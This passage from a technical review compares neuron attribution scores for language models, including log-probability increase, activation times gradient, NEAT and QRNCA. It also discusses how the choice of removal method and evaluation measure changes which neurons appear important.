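The results also lack error bars, which matter for the smaller gaps. If the reciprocal ranks have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is plausible for values between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average over 1,350 prompts is about 0.008. That is more than the gap of 0.005 in GPT2-large between probability increase and log-probability from the output alone. Over 3,141 prompts the standard error is about 0.005, well below the 0.027 lead that log-probability increase has over the next best score in Llama-7B. Log-probability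 increase is therefore probably the best score for Llama-7B on these prompts, while the order of second and third place could be chance. Every score was tested on the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would be more precise.

The table's most important omission is a gradient-based score. All eight scores come from a single forward pass, so the test shows which of the scores that need the least compute is best, but not how any of them compares with activation times gradient.

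### The same baselines in NEAT

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, reused most of these scores as baselines for a method of their own, also in GPT2-large. NEAT looks for the neurons behind a broad concept, such as hate speech, instead of a single answer. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on 2,000 hateful comments and average the final-layer vectors into one "concept vector".
2. Feed the concept vector to the model as if it were a token's embedding.
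3. For each neuron, set its output to zero and apply the final normalisation and the output embedding matrix directly after that neuron's layer.
4. Score the neuron by the total absolute change in the log-probabilities of a list of hate-related words.

Step 3 excludes any response from later layers, so NEAT measures a direct effect. Because of the absolute values, a neuron can score highly by either suppressing or promoting the listed words.

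Kavuri and colleagues removed the ten highest-ranked neurons under each method and measured how well the model predicted the last token of ten hateful sentences.

| Score used to choose the ten neurons | MRR | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT | 0.00007 | 0.0005% | −12.20 |
| Log-probability increase (redefined) | 0.102 | 10.0% | −10.88 |
| Coefficient | 0.180 | 0.7% | −5.23 |
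| Weighted inverse rank (redefined) | 0.180 | 0.7% | −5.23 |
| Weighted norm | 0.95 | 39.6% | −1.14 |
| Log-probability from the output alone | 1.0 | 85.3% | −0.19 |
| Probability increase | 1.0 | 85.3% | −0.19 |
| Norm | 1.0 | 98.7% | −0.01 |

Two of these scores have the same names as Yu and Ananiadou's but are defined differently, at least as Kavuri and colleagues write them. The original weighted inverse rank uses the target's rank among the tokens that the neuron itself promotes, whereas NEAT uses the target's rank in the model's final prediction, which is the same for every neuron.

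For example, neuron A has a coefficient of 4 and ranks the target 1,000th, while neuron B has a coefficient of 1 and ranks it first. The original score divides each coefficient by the neuron's own rank for the target, which gives 0.004 for A and 1 for B. The redefined score divides by the target's rank in the model's prediction instead. If that rank is 2, A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, so their order reverses. Dividing every coefficient by the same number doesn't change their order, so the redefined score always selects the same neurons as the coefficient alone.

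The two rows have identical averages, which fits this reading. Kavuri and colleagues also list individual results for three pairings of sentences, and the two scores match in two of them. In the third, the coefficient's figures repeat those of another pairing to four decimal places, which may be a copying error. In Yu and Ananiadou's test of the same model, where the definitions differed, removing the components ranked highest by one of these scores cut the answer's probability to 4.0%, while removing those ranked highest by the other raised it to 8.6%.

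The NEAT baseline redefines log-probability increase as the fall in the final log-probability of the model's top token when one neuron is removed. Yu and Ananiadou's version adds the neuron's output to the residual stream and reads the target token's probability at that layer. As written, the NEAT baseline therefore measures the exact total effect of removing a single neuron. Its strong result is not evidence for Yu and Ananiadou's score, which has the same name but takes far less compute.

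The new definitions cannot explain all of the changes in ranking, however, because two scores moved while keeping their original formulas. The coefficient went from the worst of eight scores on probability to one of the best, and log-probability from the output alone went from second place to nearly last. The prompts are a likely reason. Kavuri and colleagues give no figures for the intact model, but removing the neurons with the largest norms left the correct token at 98.7%, and the same choice of neurons had no effect in Yu and Ananiadou's test. GPT2-large therefore likely gave these tokens a probability near 100% before any neurons were removed. Other tokens would then have had little probability to lose, so removing highly active neurons could only lower the correct token's probability. Its large lead may also survive the loss of ten neurons that promote it directly. On such easy prompts,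 the scores that do best in a removal test may mostly be those that find neurons the whole model depends on.

Oddly, probability increase and log-probability from the output alone gave exactly the same results, including in all three listed pairings. Their stated formulas differ, and Yu and Ananiadou found that the two did not perform identically in this model.

Ten sentences are also too few for such comparisons. The redefined log-probability increase has an average MRR of 0.102 and an average probability of 10.0%, about what would result if removal left the prediction intact in one sentence and destroyed it in the other nine. That one sentence would explain why the coefficient appears to do better on probability, even though the redefined increase is far ahead on log-probability.

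NEAT's own test found a large effect, but it is hard to interpret. Removing the ten neurons dropped the correct token to between 10,000th and 19,000th place in each of the ten hateful sentences. The token's log-probability averaged −12.2, lower than the −10.8 expected from choosing at random from GPT-2's vocabulary. Such a similar drop across sentences suggests that the neurons matter for GPT2-large's predictions in general. The test would need ordinary sentences as a control to distinguish the loss of a concept from general damage.

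Kavuri and colleagues also argue that neurons chosen from one sentence do not work on another. Their example is the score that uses log-probability from the output alone, but removing the neurons it chose left the correct token in first place even on the sentence they came from. Neurons chosen by their redefined log-probability increase did work on another sentence. Removing them lowered the log-probability to −14.5 on the sentence they came from and to −14.4 on a different one.

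Their experiment on gender is better evidence that NEAT can find neurons with a specific role. They looked for neurons tied to male and female stereotypes, and tested whether the model gave more probability to masculine or feminine words after a short biography. Removing 11 "male" neurons cut accuracy on men's biographies from 98% to 5% and raised it on women's from 95% to 99%. Removing 11 "female" neurons cut accuracy on women's biographies to 3% and left men's at 97%. General damage to the model would not shift it toward feminine words in one case and masculine words in the other. However, the experiment did not test the other scores, so it does not show that NEAT is better than they are at finding such neurons.

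### Scores judged by the groups they reveal

Shilov and colleagues compared eight scores on a much larger scale, but their aim was to find the score that best reveals recurring groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They used each score to pick five neurons per layer on about a million prompts, then applied the same clustering procedure to each score's picks to form groups of 2 to 128 neurons.

They then tested all the groups on the same 852,263 prompts. A group counted as explaining a prompt if it passed three tests within the same set of layers:

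- Removing the group changed the model's prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Keeping the group, along with a few neurons that score highly on more than a fifth of all prompts, and removing all other feed-forward neurons changed it by at most 0.2.
- Removing the group as well, so that only those few general neurons remained, changed it by at least 0.7.

Any group would pass the second test in a layer that the prediction does not need, so the third test excludes those layers. The table shows the share of prompts that the first 10,000 groups explained.

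| Score used to pick the neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient, for the model's top token | 9.94% |
| The same, with standardised activations | 9.04% |
| Activation times gradient, for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation times gradient, for the margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups (control) | 2.91% |
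| Weighted norm | 2.74% |
| Coefficient | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

With this many prompts, sampling error is about 0.03 percentage points, so nearly all the gaps are too large to be explained by the random choice of prompts. Clustering could also add some variation.

Every score that used a gradient did far better than any that didn't. Including the length of the output vector barely improved on the coefficient alone. Yu and Ananiadou also found that the weighted norm and the coefficient performed about equally badly.

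The size scores fell slightly below the control, but this does not show that they are worse than choosing neurons at random. Shilov and colleagues built the control by taking the best score's successful groups and swapping neurons between them within each layer. The shuffled groups therefore consist of neurons already identified as useful using activation times gradient, but in the wrong combinations. Randomly chosen neurons would probably have explained fewer prompts.

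This evidence is indirect for someone choosing a score to explain a target token. KL divergence measures changes to the whole predicted distribution, so a group of neurons can pass without specifically affecting the target. The gradient scores use absolute values, so they don't distinguish neurons that help a token from neurons that harm it. Taking five neurons from every layer also avoids the hardest part of a top-k test, deciding whether a neuron in layer 10 matters more than one in layer 25, so a score that compares layers poorly could still do well.

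Coverage also depends on whether the same neurons recur across prompts and whether the clustering groups them together. Correctly identifying ten neurons for one unusual prompt would not raise a score's coverage. The comparison still shows that a neuron's activity alone is a poor guide to its effect on the prediction.

### Tests with partly known answers

In these tests, nobody knows in advance which neurons are responsible, so a score can be checked only by the effect of the removal. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) avoided this problem by storing information in known neurons. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older data. For each sentence, they made a fresh copy of the model, randomly sampled a small percentage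 of its feed-forward neurons from all layers, and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. Each localisation method then had to find the sampled neurons, and its recall is the share of them it selected.

The planted neurons are a useful but imperfect answer key. If a planted neuron's coefficient stays close to zero throughout the sentence, the neuron contributes almost nothing, whatever its trained vector. An accurate attribution score would leave it out, which would lower the score's recall. The planted neurons are also scattered at random, whereas ordinary training may store information in particular layers.

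Chang and colleagues therefore added a removal test on passages that the models had memorised during their original training and could reproduce almost word for word when given the start. After removing the selected neurons, they gave the model the correct text up to each point and counted how many next tokens it still predicted correctly. They also measured the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single edits needed to turn one text into another. A good method should make the model forget the chosen passage but still remember the others.

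They tested five methods:

- Activations, a score based on how active neurons are, following Geva and colleagues
- Integrated gradients, as Dai and colleagues defined them for single neurons
- Zero-Out, a brute-force search for the neurons that matter most
- Slimming, adapted from methods for pruning networks
- Hard Concrete, also adapted from pruning, which learns a mask over the neurons

Both benchmarks rank the five methods in the same order, with Hard Concrete first. Five methods can be ranked in 120 ways, so this agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. It supports the removal test, which has no answer key but produced the same ranking as a test that has one. However, the five methods differ greatly in kind, and a removal test might rank closely related scores less reliably.

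Removing the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected in Pythia-6.9B stopped the model from reproducing 57.7% of the memorised tokens on average. Zero-Out did less well, even though it selects neurons by actually removing them. Similarly, in *Matryoshka attribution*, replacing one component at a time did worse than learned masks.

All five methods struggled to erase one passage without harming the others, so the neurons they found also helped the model recall other text. Most of the comparisons above would miss this problem because they measure only the effect on the target. A neuron that supports every prediction would easily pass such a test, even though it explains little about any particular prediction.

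Yu and Ananiadou ran a test of this kind on attention heads. For each kind of fact, they summed the log-probability increase over whole heads and removed the top 1%, which is seven heads in GPT2-large and ten in Llama-7B. The probability of answers of the same kind fell by 53.3% in GPT2-large and 48.2% in Llama-7B, compared with 9.5% and 8.7% for unrelated kinds of fact. However, the heads for languages, capitals and countries overlapped heavily, and removing one set also damaged the other two kinds of answer. Telling capitals from colours is also much easier than telling one memorised passage from another.

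Feucht and colleagues (2026) had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out addition, both for plain numbers and in questions about hours, months and weekdays. Shilov and colleagues used these neurons as another partial answer key, checking whether activation times gradient would find them. They averaged the score over 256 prompts of each type and took the 40 highest-ranked neurons in that layer.

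| Type of prompt | Known neurons | Found in the top 40 | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 | 60.7% |
| Hours | 26 | 20 | 76.9% |
| Months | 16 | 13 | 81.3% |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 | 93.3% |

The layer has 14,336 neurons, so 40 random picks would include fewer than 0.1 known addition neurons on average. Activation times gradient clearly finds real structure.

The test is easier than a full ranking because Shilov and colleagues already knew which layer to search. It also provides little evidence about false positives. For weekdays, 26 of the top 40 neurons were not on the list, and they could be errors or neurons that do something else the answer requires. The list came from another method, which trained on arithmetic tasks to find the relevant directions in the layer's output and then selected neurons whose output vectors point along them. The list could therefore omit neurons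 that affect the answer in a different way. Shilov and colleagues ran this check with only one score, so it cannot show whether a score that takes less compute would have recovered the same neurons.

### Where the methods agree

Attribution methods can also be compared by how similarly they rank the same components. *Matryoshka attribution* does this with Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of two rankings and ignores the size of the scores. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. The paper compares rankings of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and averages the correlations over the tasks of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

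MAttr's rankings clearly differed from those of the weaker gradient methods only for feed-forward blocks. The stronger methods gave rankings similar to MAttr's. These methods included learned masks, replacing one component at a time, and expected gradients (a variant of integrated gradients that measures the slope at random points along the path). The difference is therefore mainly between weak and strong methods and does not mean that the importance of feed-forward blocks is arbitrary.

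In Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' tests, attribution patching likewise did much better on attention outputs than on feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Small, but in Qwen2-7B it did poorly on both.

The choice of method matters more for feed-forward blocks, which contain the neurons, than for attention heads, so a comparison limited to heads could make scores look more interchangeable than they are. Results for whole blocks don't establish whether the methods also disagree about single neurons, because a block in Llama-3.1-8B combines the outputs of 14,336 neurons, and errors in their individual scores may cancel or add up in the total.

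Two scores can rank components similarly and still perform differently when tested. Replacing one component at a time gave an order close to MAttr's but did much worse on the retention test. Two rankings can correlate well over all components and still differ at the top of the list, which is the only part that a test with a small k uses.

### Vocabulary scores against gradient scores

The comparisons cover different families of scores:

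| Comparison | Size | Vocabulary projection | Gradients | Exact effect of one part | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Ananiadou | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kavuri and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shilov and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Matryoshka attribution* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these five papers tested a vocabulary score and a gradient score on the same prompts. Yu and Ananiadou list this comparison as future work. Size scores are the only baseline that both kinds of score were tested against. Log-probability increase beat size scores in Yu and Ananiadou's test, and activation times gradient beat them in Shilov and colleagues' test. These results don't show which of the two is better, because the tests used different models, prompts and measures.

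Jantsch and colleagues tested LTP, which sends the target's output embedding backward through the layers. In a removal test on factual prompts, they found no clear difference between LTP and attribution patching.

Gradient scores might be expected to do better, because they estimate the total effect that a removal test measures. Yu and Ananiadou's results for query neurons also suggest that effects through later layers are large on their prompts. But with only ten neurons to remove, the best choices may be late neurons with strong direct effects. The two scores are nearly the same for those neurons, and a gradient score that overrates a few early neurons could do worse.

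Adding activation times gradient to the eight-score table could settle the question for these two models with little compute. It would take one extra backward pass per prompt to choose the neurons, or about 4,500 passes in total, and one rerun per prompt to test them.

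## What counts as removing a neuron

In a removal test the rest of the model keeps running, so the experimenter has to replace the neuron's coefficient with some value. That value is usually zero, but there are several alternatives, and the choice can determine whether a neuron looks vital or irrelevant.

### What takes the neuron's place

Setting the neuron's output vector to zero in the model's weights switches the neuron off on every prompt and at every token position. This shows how the trained model performs without the neuron. The method is easy because the experimenter edits the weights once and then runs the model as normal. It suits people who want to edit or prune a model.

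Setting the activation to zero makes m zero during one run, at positions the experimenter chooses, without changing the weights. This measures how much a particular prediction depends on the vector the neuron adds at those positions.

Mean replacement sets the neuron's activation m to its average over a set of prompts. This tests whether the prediction depends on how m differs from that average. Its advantage is that any constant contribution stays in place, so later layers receive roughly their normal input.

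The experimenter can also take m from a contrasting prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is" for "The capital of France is". This tests whether the neuron carries the information that separates the two prompts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, gives the main argument for this method, which is that the component only takes values that some input would actually produce. However, the second prompt largely defines what the test is about, a point *MIB* credits to Miller and colleagues (2024). For example, if the second prompt swaps a name for a random one, the test is about how the model prefers the right name to a random name, a narrower question than how it produces the right name at all.

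Resampling takes m from a randomly chosen prompt, so it doesn't require designing pairs. Optimal ablation ("ablation" is the common term for removal) uses the constant that does the least damage on average over many prompts. Li and Janson (2024) proposed it in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* to measure how well the model could do without the information a component carries.

### A neuron that is always active

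Suppose a neuron's coefficient is about 5 on nearly every prompt and 5.2 on this one. Each unit of the coefficient adds 0.6 to the target token's logit and nothing to any other token's. The intact model gives the target a probability of 0.80.

| Removal | Coefficient becomes | Fall in the target's logit | Target's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Zero | 0 | 3.12 | 0.15 |
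| Mean | 5.0 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Contrasting prompt | 4.9 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Optimal constant | about 5 | about 0.12 | about 0.78 |

Both conclusions are correct. The model depends on the neuron's output to predict the target, but that output carries almost no information specific to this prompt. The neuron acts much like a constant bias towards one token.

The result of mean replacement also depends on which prompts are averaged. If the neuron activates at 5 on all questions about capitals but near zero in ordinary text, replacing its activation with the mean over capital questions makes it look negligible, while using the mean over ordinary text makes it look vital.

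Mean replacement can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose another neuron has a coefficient of 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 1, a value it never takes. On a prompt where its coefficient is 0, zeroing the neuron changes nothing, but "removing" it by mean replacement adds its output vector to the residual stream. If that vector favours a competing token, the target's probability falls, and the test counts the neuron as important even though it did nothing in the original run.

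### Lost information and misleading information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information about the prompt that later layers needed, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may create a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

Their case for optimal ablation rests on this distinction. Replacing a component's output with any constant, including zero or the mean, removes all the information it carried about the individual prompt. So if zeroing a component raises the model's error by 9 and the best constant raises it by 1, the loss of information can't explain the other 8. The same reasoning applies to resampling, which amounts to drawing a constant at random, because the average increase in error over many draws can't be lower than the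 increase from the best constant.

Li and Janson find the constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent until the model's predictions are as close as possible to the intact model's. They compared the methods on attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which the model has to choose between two names.

| Replacement | Damage from the optimal constant, as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with contrasting prompts |
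|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Contrasting prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing did about nine times as much damage as substituting the best constant. The correlations matter more for judging attribution scores because they show that the removal method also changes how components rank. Agreement with the ranking from contrasting prompts does not prove that a ranking is right, but zeroing clearly ranks components differently from the other methods.

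The gap may be smaller for single neurons. Attention heads and whole blocks rarely output values close to zero, but a GPT-2 neuron's coefficient is near zero whenever its input is clearly negative, so zero is an ordinary value for many neurons.

Optimal ablation is also hard to use in the usual top-k test. On a single prompt, the constant that does the least damage is the neuron's original value, so the measured importance would be zero for every neuron. The constant therefore has to be learned from many prompts. The best constants for ten neurons depend on which ten they are, so a test that selects new neurons for every sentence would need a new round of training each time. A learned constant can also help the model predict the answer. If "English" is the answer to most of the questions, the best constant may well push the model towards "English", which would make the removed neurons look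 less important than they were.

### Positions that the score never looked at

Log-probability increase and the other projection scores measure what a neuron adds at the last token position, where the model predicts the target, but zeroing the neuron's weights removes it at every position. In the Tim Duncan example, the layer-5 neuron matters because of its activity at "can", several tokens before the prediction. The removal test includes that contribution, while a score computed at the last position can miss it completely.

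Suppose that the effects of two neurons on the target's log-probability simply add up:

| Neuron | Effect at the last position | Effect through earlier positions | Fall when the weights are zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | +0.3 | +1.5 | 1.8 |

A score that accurately measures the effect at the last position ranks A first, and does worse on the test as a result. Another score might rank B first by accident, perhaps because B has a large output vector, and would do better on the test because of an effect it wasn't designed to measure.

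Li and Janson's work on factual prompts suggests how much token position matters. They hid the subject of a sentence from GPT-2 XL by replacing its embeddings with a learned constant, then restored the original outputs of several neighbouring attention layers. At the last position, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the correct answer, while groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered only 1.7% on average. At the subject's positions, layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30 helped most. A score computed only at the last position would therefore miss the effect of the early layers at the subject's tokens.

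The experimenter can remove the mismatch in two simple ways. One is to zero the activation at the last position only, which is the fair test for a score that describes that position. The other is to score the neuron at every position before zeroing the weights. This is easy for gradient scores, because one backward pass gives the gradient at all positions, and the experimenter can add up each neuron's scores across them.

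### Changing the scale for everything else

Edin and colleagues note that normalisation magnifies what remains of the residual stream after a removal. GPT-2 and Llama normalise the stream before every attention and feed-forward block as well as at the end, so the magnification affects the input to every later block.

The size of this effect depends on the replacement value. Suppose the always-active neuron has an output vector of length 2, so that it adds a vector of length 10.4, and the rest of the stream has length 24 and is at right angles to it. The whole stream is then about 26.2 long. Zeroing the neuron shortens the stream to 24, and the next normalisation scales up the rest by 9%. Replacing the neuron's activation with its mean shortens the stream only to 26.0, so the rest grows by 0.6%.

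Part of the damage from zeroing is therefore unrelated to which tokens the neuron favours. Removing any other vector of the same length at right angles to the rest would have changed the scale just as much. Most single neurons add far less than this one, so the problem is more serious for tests that remove hundreds of neurons or a whole block. An experimenter could measure this part of the damage by repeating the removal with every scaling factor held at its value from the original run.

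### Evidence that the choice changes the result

An early study of activation patching had already shown this sensitivity. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reversed the removal test by damaging the key words of a prompt, restoring the original activations of one component or a few neighbouring layers, and measuring how far this recovered the original answer. It compared adding strong random noise to the key words' embeddings with swapping the words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

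With noise, the feed-forward layers around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL scored highest as the site where the model recalls facts. With swapped words, that peak almost vanished. The highest value under noise was two to five times that under swapping, across different numbers of restored layers. The two methods also identified different attention heads on the task with two names. Noise gave a negative score to a head that earlier work had found helpful, apparently because the noise disrupted the head's normal attention pattern.

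Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words rather than adding noise because swapping keeps the input familiar to the model. They do not claim that the results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave sharper peaks than noise did. They altered only the input, so their results are indirect evidence about neuron removal.

Li and Janson found that the method of removal can also affect how good a known circuit looks. They took two circuits (sets of components and connections thought to carry out a task) that researchers had identified by hand, and removed everything else. When they replaced the removed parts with optimal constants, an automatic search found circuits of the same size with only 29% less error than the hand-made circuit on one task and 42% less on the other, so the hand-made circuits looked close to the best possible. With the other kinds of removal, the search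 found smaller circuits with 70% to 85% less error.

Mueller and colleagues varied the reference value inside the score instead. They calculated attribution patching scores for the connections between components, using either means or contrasting prompts as the reference, and tested both sets with contrasting prompts. The scores based on contrasting prompts did better in all 11 combinations of model and task, with an average error of 0.08 versus 0.19. Mueller and colleagues expected this because those scores matched the test conditions.

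They also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check the scores without removing anything. The order of the scoring methods reversed on this model. The chance that a connection inside the circuit outranked one outside it was 0.78 for scores based on means, 0.77 for optimal constants and 0.73 for contrasting prompts. These differences are small and come from one model, but they suggest that much of the advantage on the other tasks came from the match between score and test.

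In *GKnow*, a study of how language models predict gender, Veloso and Schütze (2026) give the most direct comparison of removal methods for single neurons. Some of their prompts rely on a stereotype, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't", and others on the meaning of a word, such as "The woman is nice, isn't". They used integrated gradients to find the neurons behind stereotyped predictions in Llama-3.1-8B, and removed the same 50 neurons in two ways. The table shows how the model divided its probability among the expected word, the word for the opposite gender and a neutral word.

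| Prompts and word | Intact model | 50 neurons set to zero | 50 neurons set to their means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped: expected | 67.7% | 47.0% | 61.5% |
| Stereotyped: opposite gender | 28.9% | 23.8% | 31.2% |
| Stereotyped: neutral | 3.4% | 29.2% | 7.3% |
| Factual: expected | 91.5% | 79.9% | 88.2% |
| Factual: opposite gender | 7.2% | 12.4% | 9.7% |
| Factual: neutral | 1.3% | 7.8% | 2.1% |

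Zeroing lowered the expected word's share more than three times as much as mean replacement did, on both kinds of prompt. With only ten neurons removed, zeroing lowered the share on stereotyped prompts by a statistically significant 4.1 points, while mean replacement lowered it by 1.2 points, which was not significant.

The two methods also lead to different accounts of what the neurons do. On stereotyped prompts, zeroing shifted probability from both genders to the neutral word, whereas mean replacement slightly raised the opposite gender's share. This could be because the neurons promote gendered words in general on these prompts and depend only a little on which gender the prompt suggests. Zeroing would then remove the constant part of their activation, as it does for the neuron that is always at 5, and mean replacement would keep it.

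The comparison between the two methods is not neutral, because Veloso and Schütze's version of integrated gradients measures each neuron's effect relative to zero. A score that measured effects relative to the mean might have chosen neurons for which mean replacement does more damage. Veloso and Schütze also warn that either replacement could put the model in an internal state that never occurred in training.

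### The case for zeroing

Zeroing is simple and easy to repeat because it needs no second prompt, no training and no choice of prompts to average over. Two groups that zero the same neurons at the same positions should get the same result.

Setting the coefficient to zero also matches how researchers define many of the scores. Log-probability increase, activation times gradient and the usual form of integrated gradients all compare the neuron's actual coefficient with zero. For the neuron with a coefficient of 5.2, a perfect score of this kind would predict a fall of 3.12 in the target's logit. A test with mean replacement would find a fall of 0.12, so the score would look badly wrong even though it exactly predicted the effect of setting the coefficient to zero.

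Vocabulary projection depends on zeroing in another way. Li and Janson point out that applying the output embedding matrix to the residual stream partway through a model is equivalent to zeroing all the later layers. A projection score therefore already assumes a much larger removal than the one in the test.

When a score is defined against zero, zeroing is a suitable way to test whether it estimates what it is meant to. Zeroing is less suitable for comparing scores with different reference values, because it favours those defined against zero, just as contrasting prompts favoured the matching scores in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Gradient scores can avoid this problem because their reference value is easy to change. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between m and its mean gives the version that suits mean replacement. A researcher could then test each version with its matching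 kind of removal and see whether the same family of scores does best both times.

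## Whether a fall in the target token's probability is the right measure

Researchers usually measure the effect of removing neurons by the change in the target token's probability, but some use its log-probability, logit, rank or lead over a competing token. The choice of measure can change which of two attribution scores appears better at identifying important neurons. A fall in any of these measures may also come from general damage to the model.

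### What each measure counts

Suppose a researcher tests two attribution scores on the same two prompts. The intact model gives the target token a probability of 0.9 on the first prompt and 0.01 on the second. Removing the neurons that rank highest on score A lowers the first probability to 0.6 and leaves the second unchanged. Removing the neurons that rank highest on score B leaves the first unchanged and lowers the second to 0.0001.

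| Neurons removed | Mean probability | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.455 | −2.36 |
| Chosen by score A | 0.305 | −2.56 |
| Chosen by score B | 0.450 | −4.66 |

Removing A's neurons reduced the target token's mean probability about 30 times as much as removing B's did, but removing B's reduced its mean log-probability about 11 times as much as removing A's did.

Probability is the better measure of what users would notice. If the model samples its next token, removing A results in 30 fewer correct answers per 100 on the first prompt, while removing B results in about one fewer on the second. Log-probability is better at detecting changes inside the model, such as the hundredfold drop in the target's probability when B is removed. But log-probability has no lower limit, so a few prompts with very unlikely targets can dominate the average.

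Log-probability also understates changes to likely tokens. If a removal affects only the target's logit, that logit must fall by 1.79 to lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, but the log-probability falls by only 0.41. For the fall from 0.01 to 0.0001, both the logit and the log-probability fall by about 4.6. The raw logit avoids this understatement but ignores the competing tokens.

The logit difference corrects for this by subtracting the logit of one chosen competitor from the target's. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so it doesn't change when both probabilities change by the same factor. If the target falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the competitor from 0.1 to 0.01, the logit difference stays at 1.61, though the target has lost 90% of its probability. The choice of competitor also matters, because a neuron that raises the logit of "Paris" relative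 to "London" may not raise it relative to "the". Mueller and colleagues use the logit difference, as Zhang and Nanda recommend, but note that no measure is perfect and that the choice of measure helps define the task.

Rank does not measure margins. On the first prompt, the target stays in first place with a probability of 0.6, so removing A does not change the mean reciprocal rank. This average mostly reflects whether targets lose first place, because dropping from first to second lowers a prompt's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while dropping from tenth to last lowers it by less than 0.1.

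### Specific effects and general damage

Removing a neuron that every prediction depends on also lowers the target's probability, so researchers usually repeat the removal on unrelated prompts as a control. How specific the effect looks depends partly on the measure. When Yu and Ananiadou removed the top attention heads for one kind of fact from Llama-7B, the probability of related answers fell 5.5 times as much as that of unrelated ones, but their mean reciprocal rank fell 8.6 times as much (32.8% against 3.8%). Unrelated answers probably lost some probability while keeping their place in the ranking.

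Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, made specificity part of the score itself. Their method, QRNCA, turns each question into a multiple-choice question, so the target is a single option letter even if the full answer is long. It scores neurons with integrated gradients over three wordings of the question, and multiplies each score by a factor that favours neurons selected for few questions:

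factor = log(number of questions / (number of questions that select the neuron + 1))

With 600 questions, the factor is 4.6 for a neuron selected for five questions and 0.7 for one selected for 299. QRNCA then discards "common neurons", which are those selected for more than 30% of questions. Some of these promote option letters. Removing a neuron that promotes "C" would lower the probability of the correct answer on every question whose correct option is C, whatever its subject.

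Chen and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with 552 questions on six school subjects and 600 factual questions in six languages. They set the selected neurons, typically 12 to 17 per question, to zero. They then divided the average change in the correct answer's probability on related questions by the change on unrelated ones. They also counted how often the model's answer flipped between right and wrong.

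| Neurons set to zero | Subjects: related/unrelated | Languages: related/unrelated | Subjects: answers flipped | Languages: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Most active | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Integrated gradients ("knowledge neurons") | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.8% | 16.0% |
| QRNCA | 5.6 | 36.0 | 18.2% | 24.8% |

On the language questions, QRNCA flipped about 1.5 times as many answers as the knowledge-neuron method, but its ratio was 20 times as high. Much of its advantage there therefore comes from doing less harm to unrelated questions, which a test of the target alone would miss. Discarding the common neurons accounts for a large part of this. When Chen and colleagues kept them, the ratio fell from 36.0 to 8.5 for languages and from 5.6 to 1.8 for school subjects.

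However, a ratio does not show the size of the effect. Changes of 3.6% and 0.1% give the same ratio as changes of 72% and 2%, and when both changes are tiny, noise can produce almost any ratio. The test also favours QRNCA because the method is designed to avoid neurons that recur across questions, which are the ones most likely to affect unrelated questions.

Whether an attribution score should avoid neurons that support every prediction depends on its purpose. It should include them if the goal is to find the neurons that the target's probability depends on. But they don't help explain why the model chose this token over another, and they are poor choices for editing one fact without changing others.

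### Which tokens gain

Probabilities add up to one, so other tokens must gain whatever the target loses. If removing neurons changes the prediction from "Paris" to "London", those neurons probably helped the model choose between cities. If the lost probability spreads over unrelated words, the removal has probably damaged the model more broadly.

Veloso and Schütze's study of gender shows why it matters which other words gain. When they zeroed the 50 neurons behind stereotyped predictions in Llama-3.1-8B, the share of stereotyped prompts on which the model preferred the expected word fell from 78.8% to 52.5%. The share for the opposite-gender word also fell, from 21.3% to 17.5%, while the share for the neutral word rose from 0% to 30%. The fall for the expected word alone could not have shown whether the model had switched gender or become more neutral.

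The same removal also affected prompts in which a word's meaning determines the gender. The intact model preferred the expected word on all of these prompts. After the removal, it preferred the opposite-gender word on 5.5% of them and the neutral word on 5.0%. Veloso and Schütze warn that researchers who tested only stereotypes would consider the removal a success and miss this loss of correct information.

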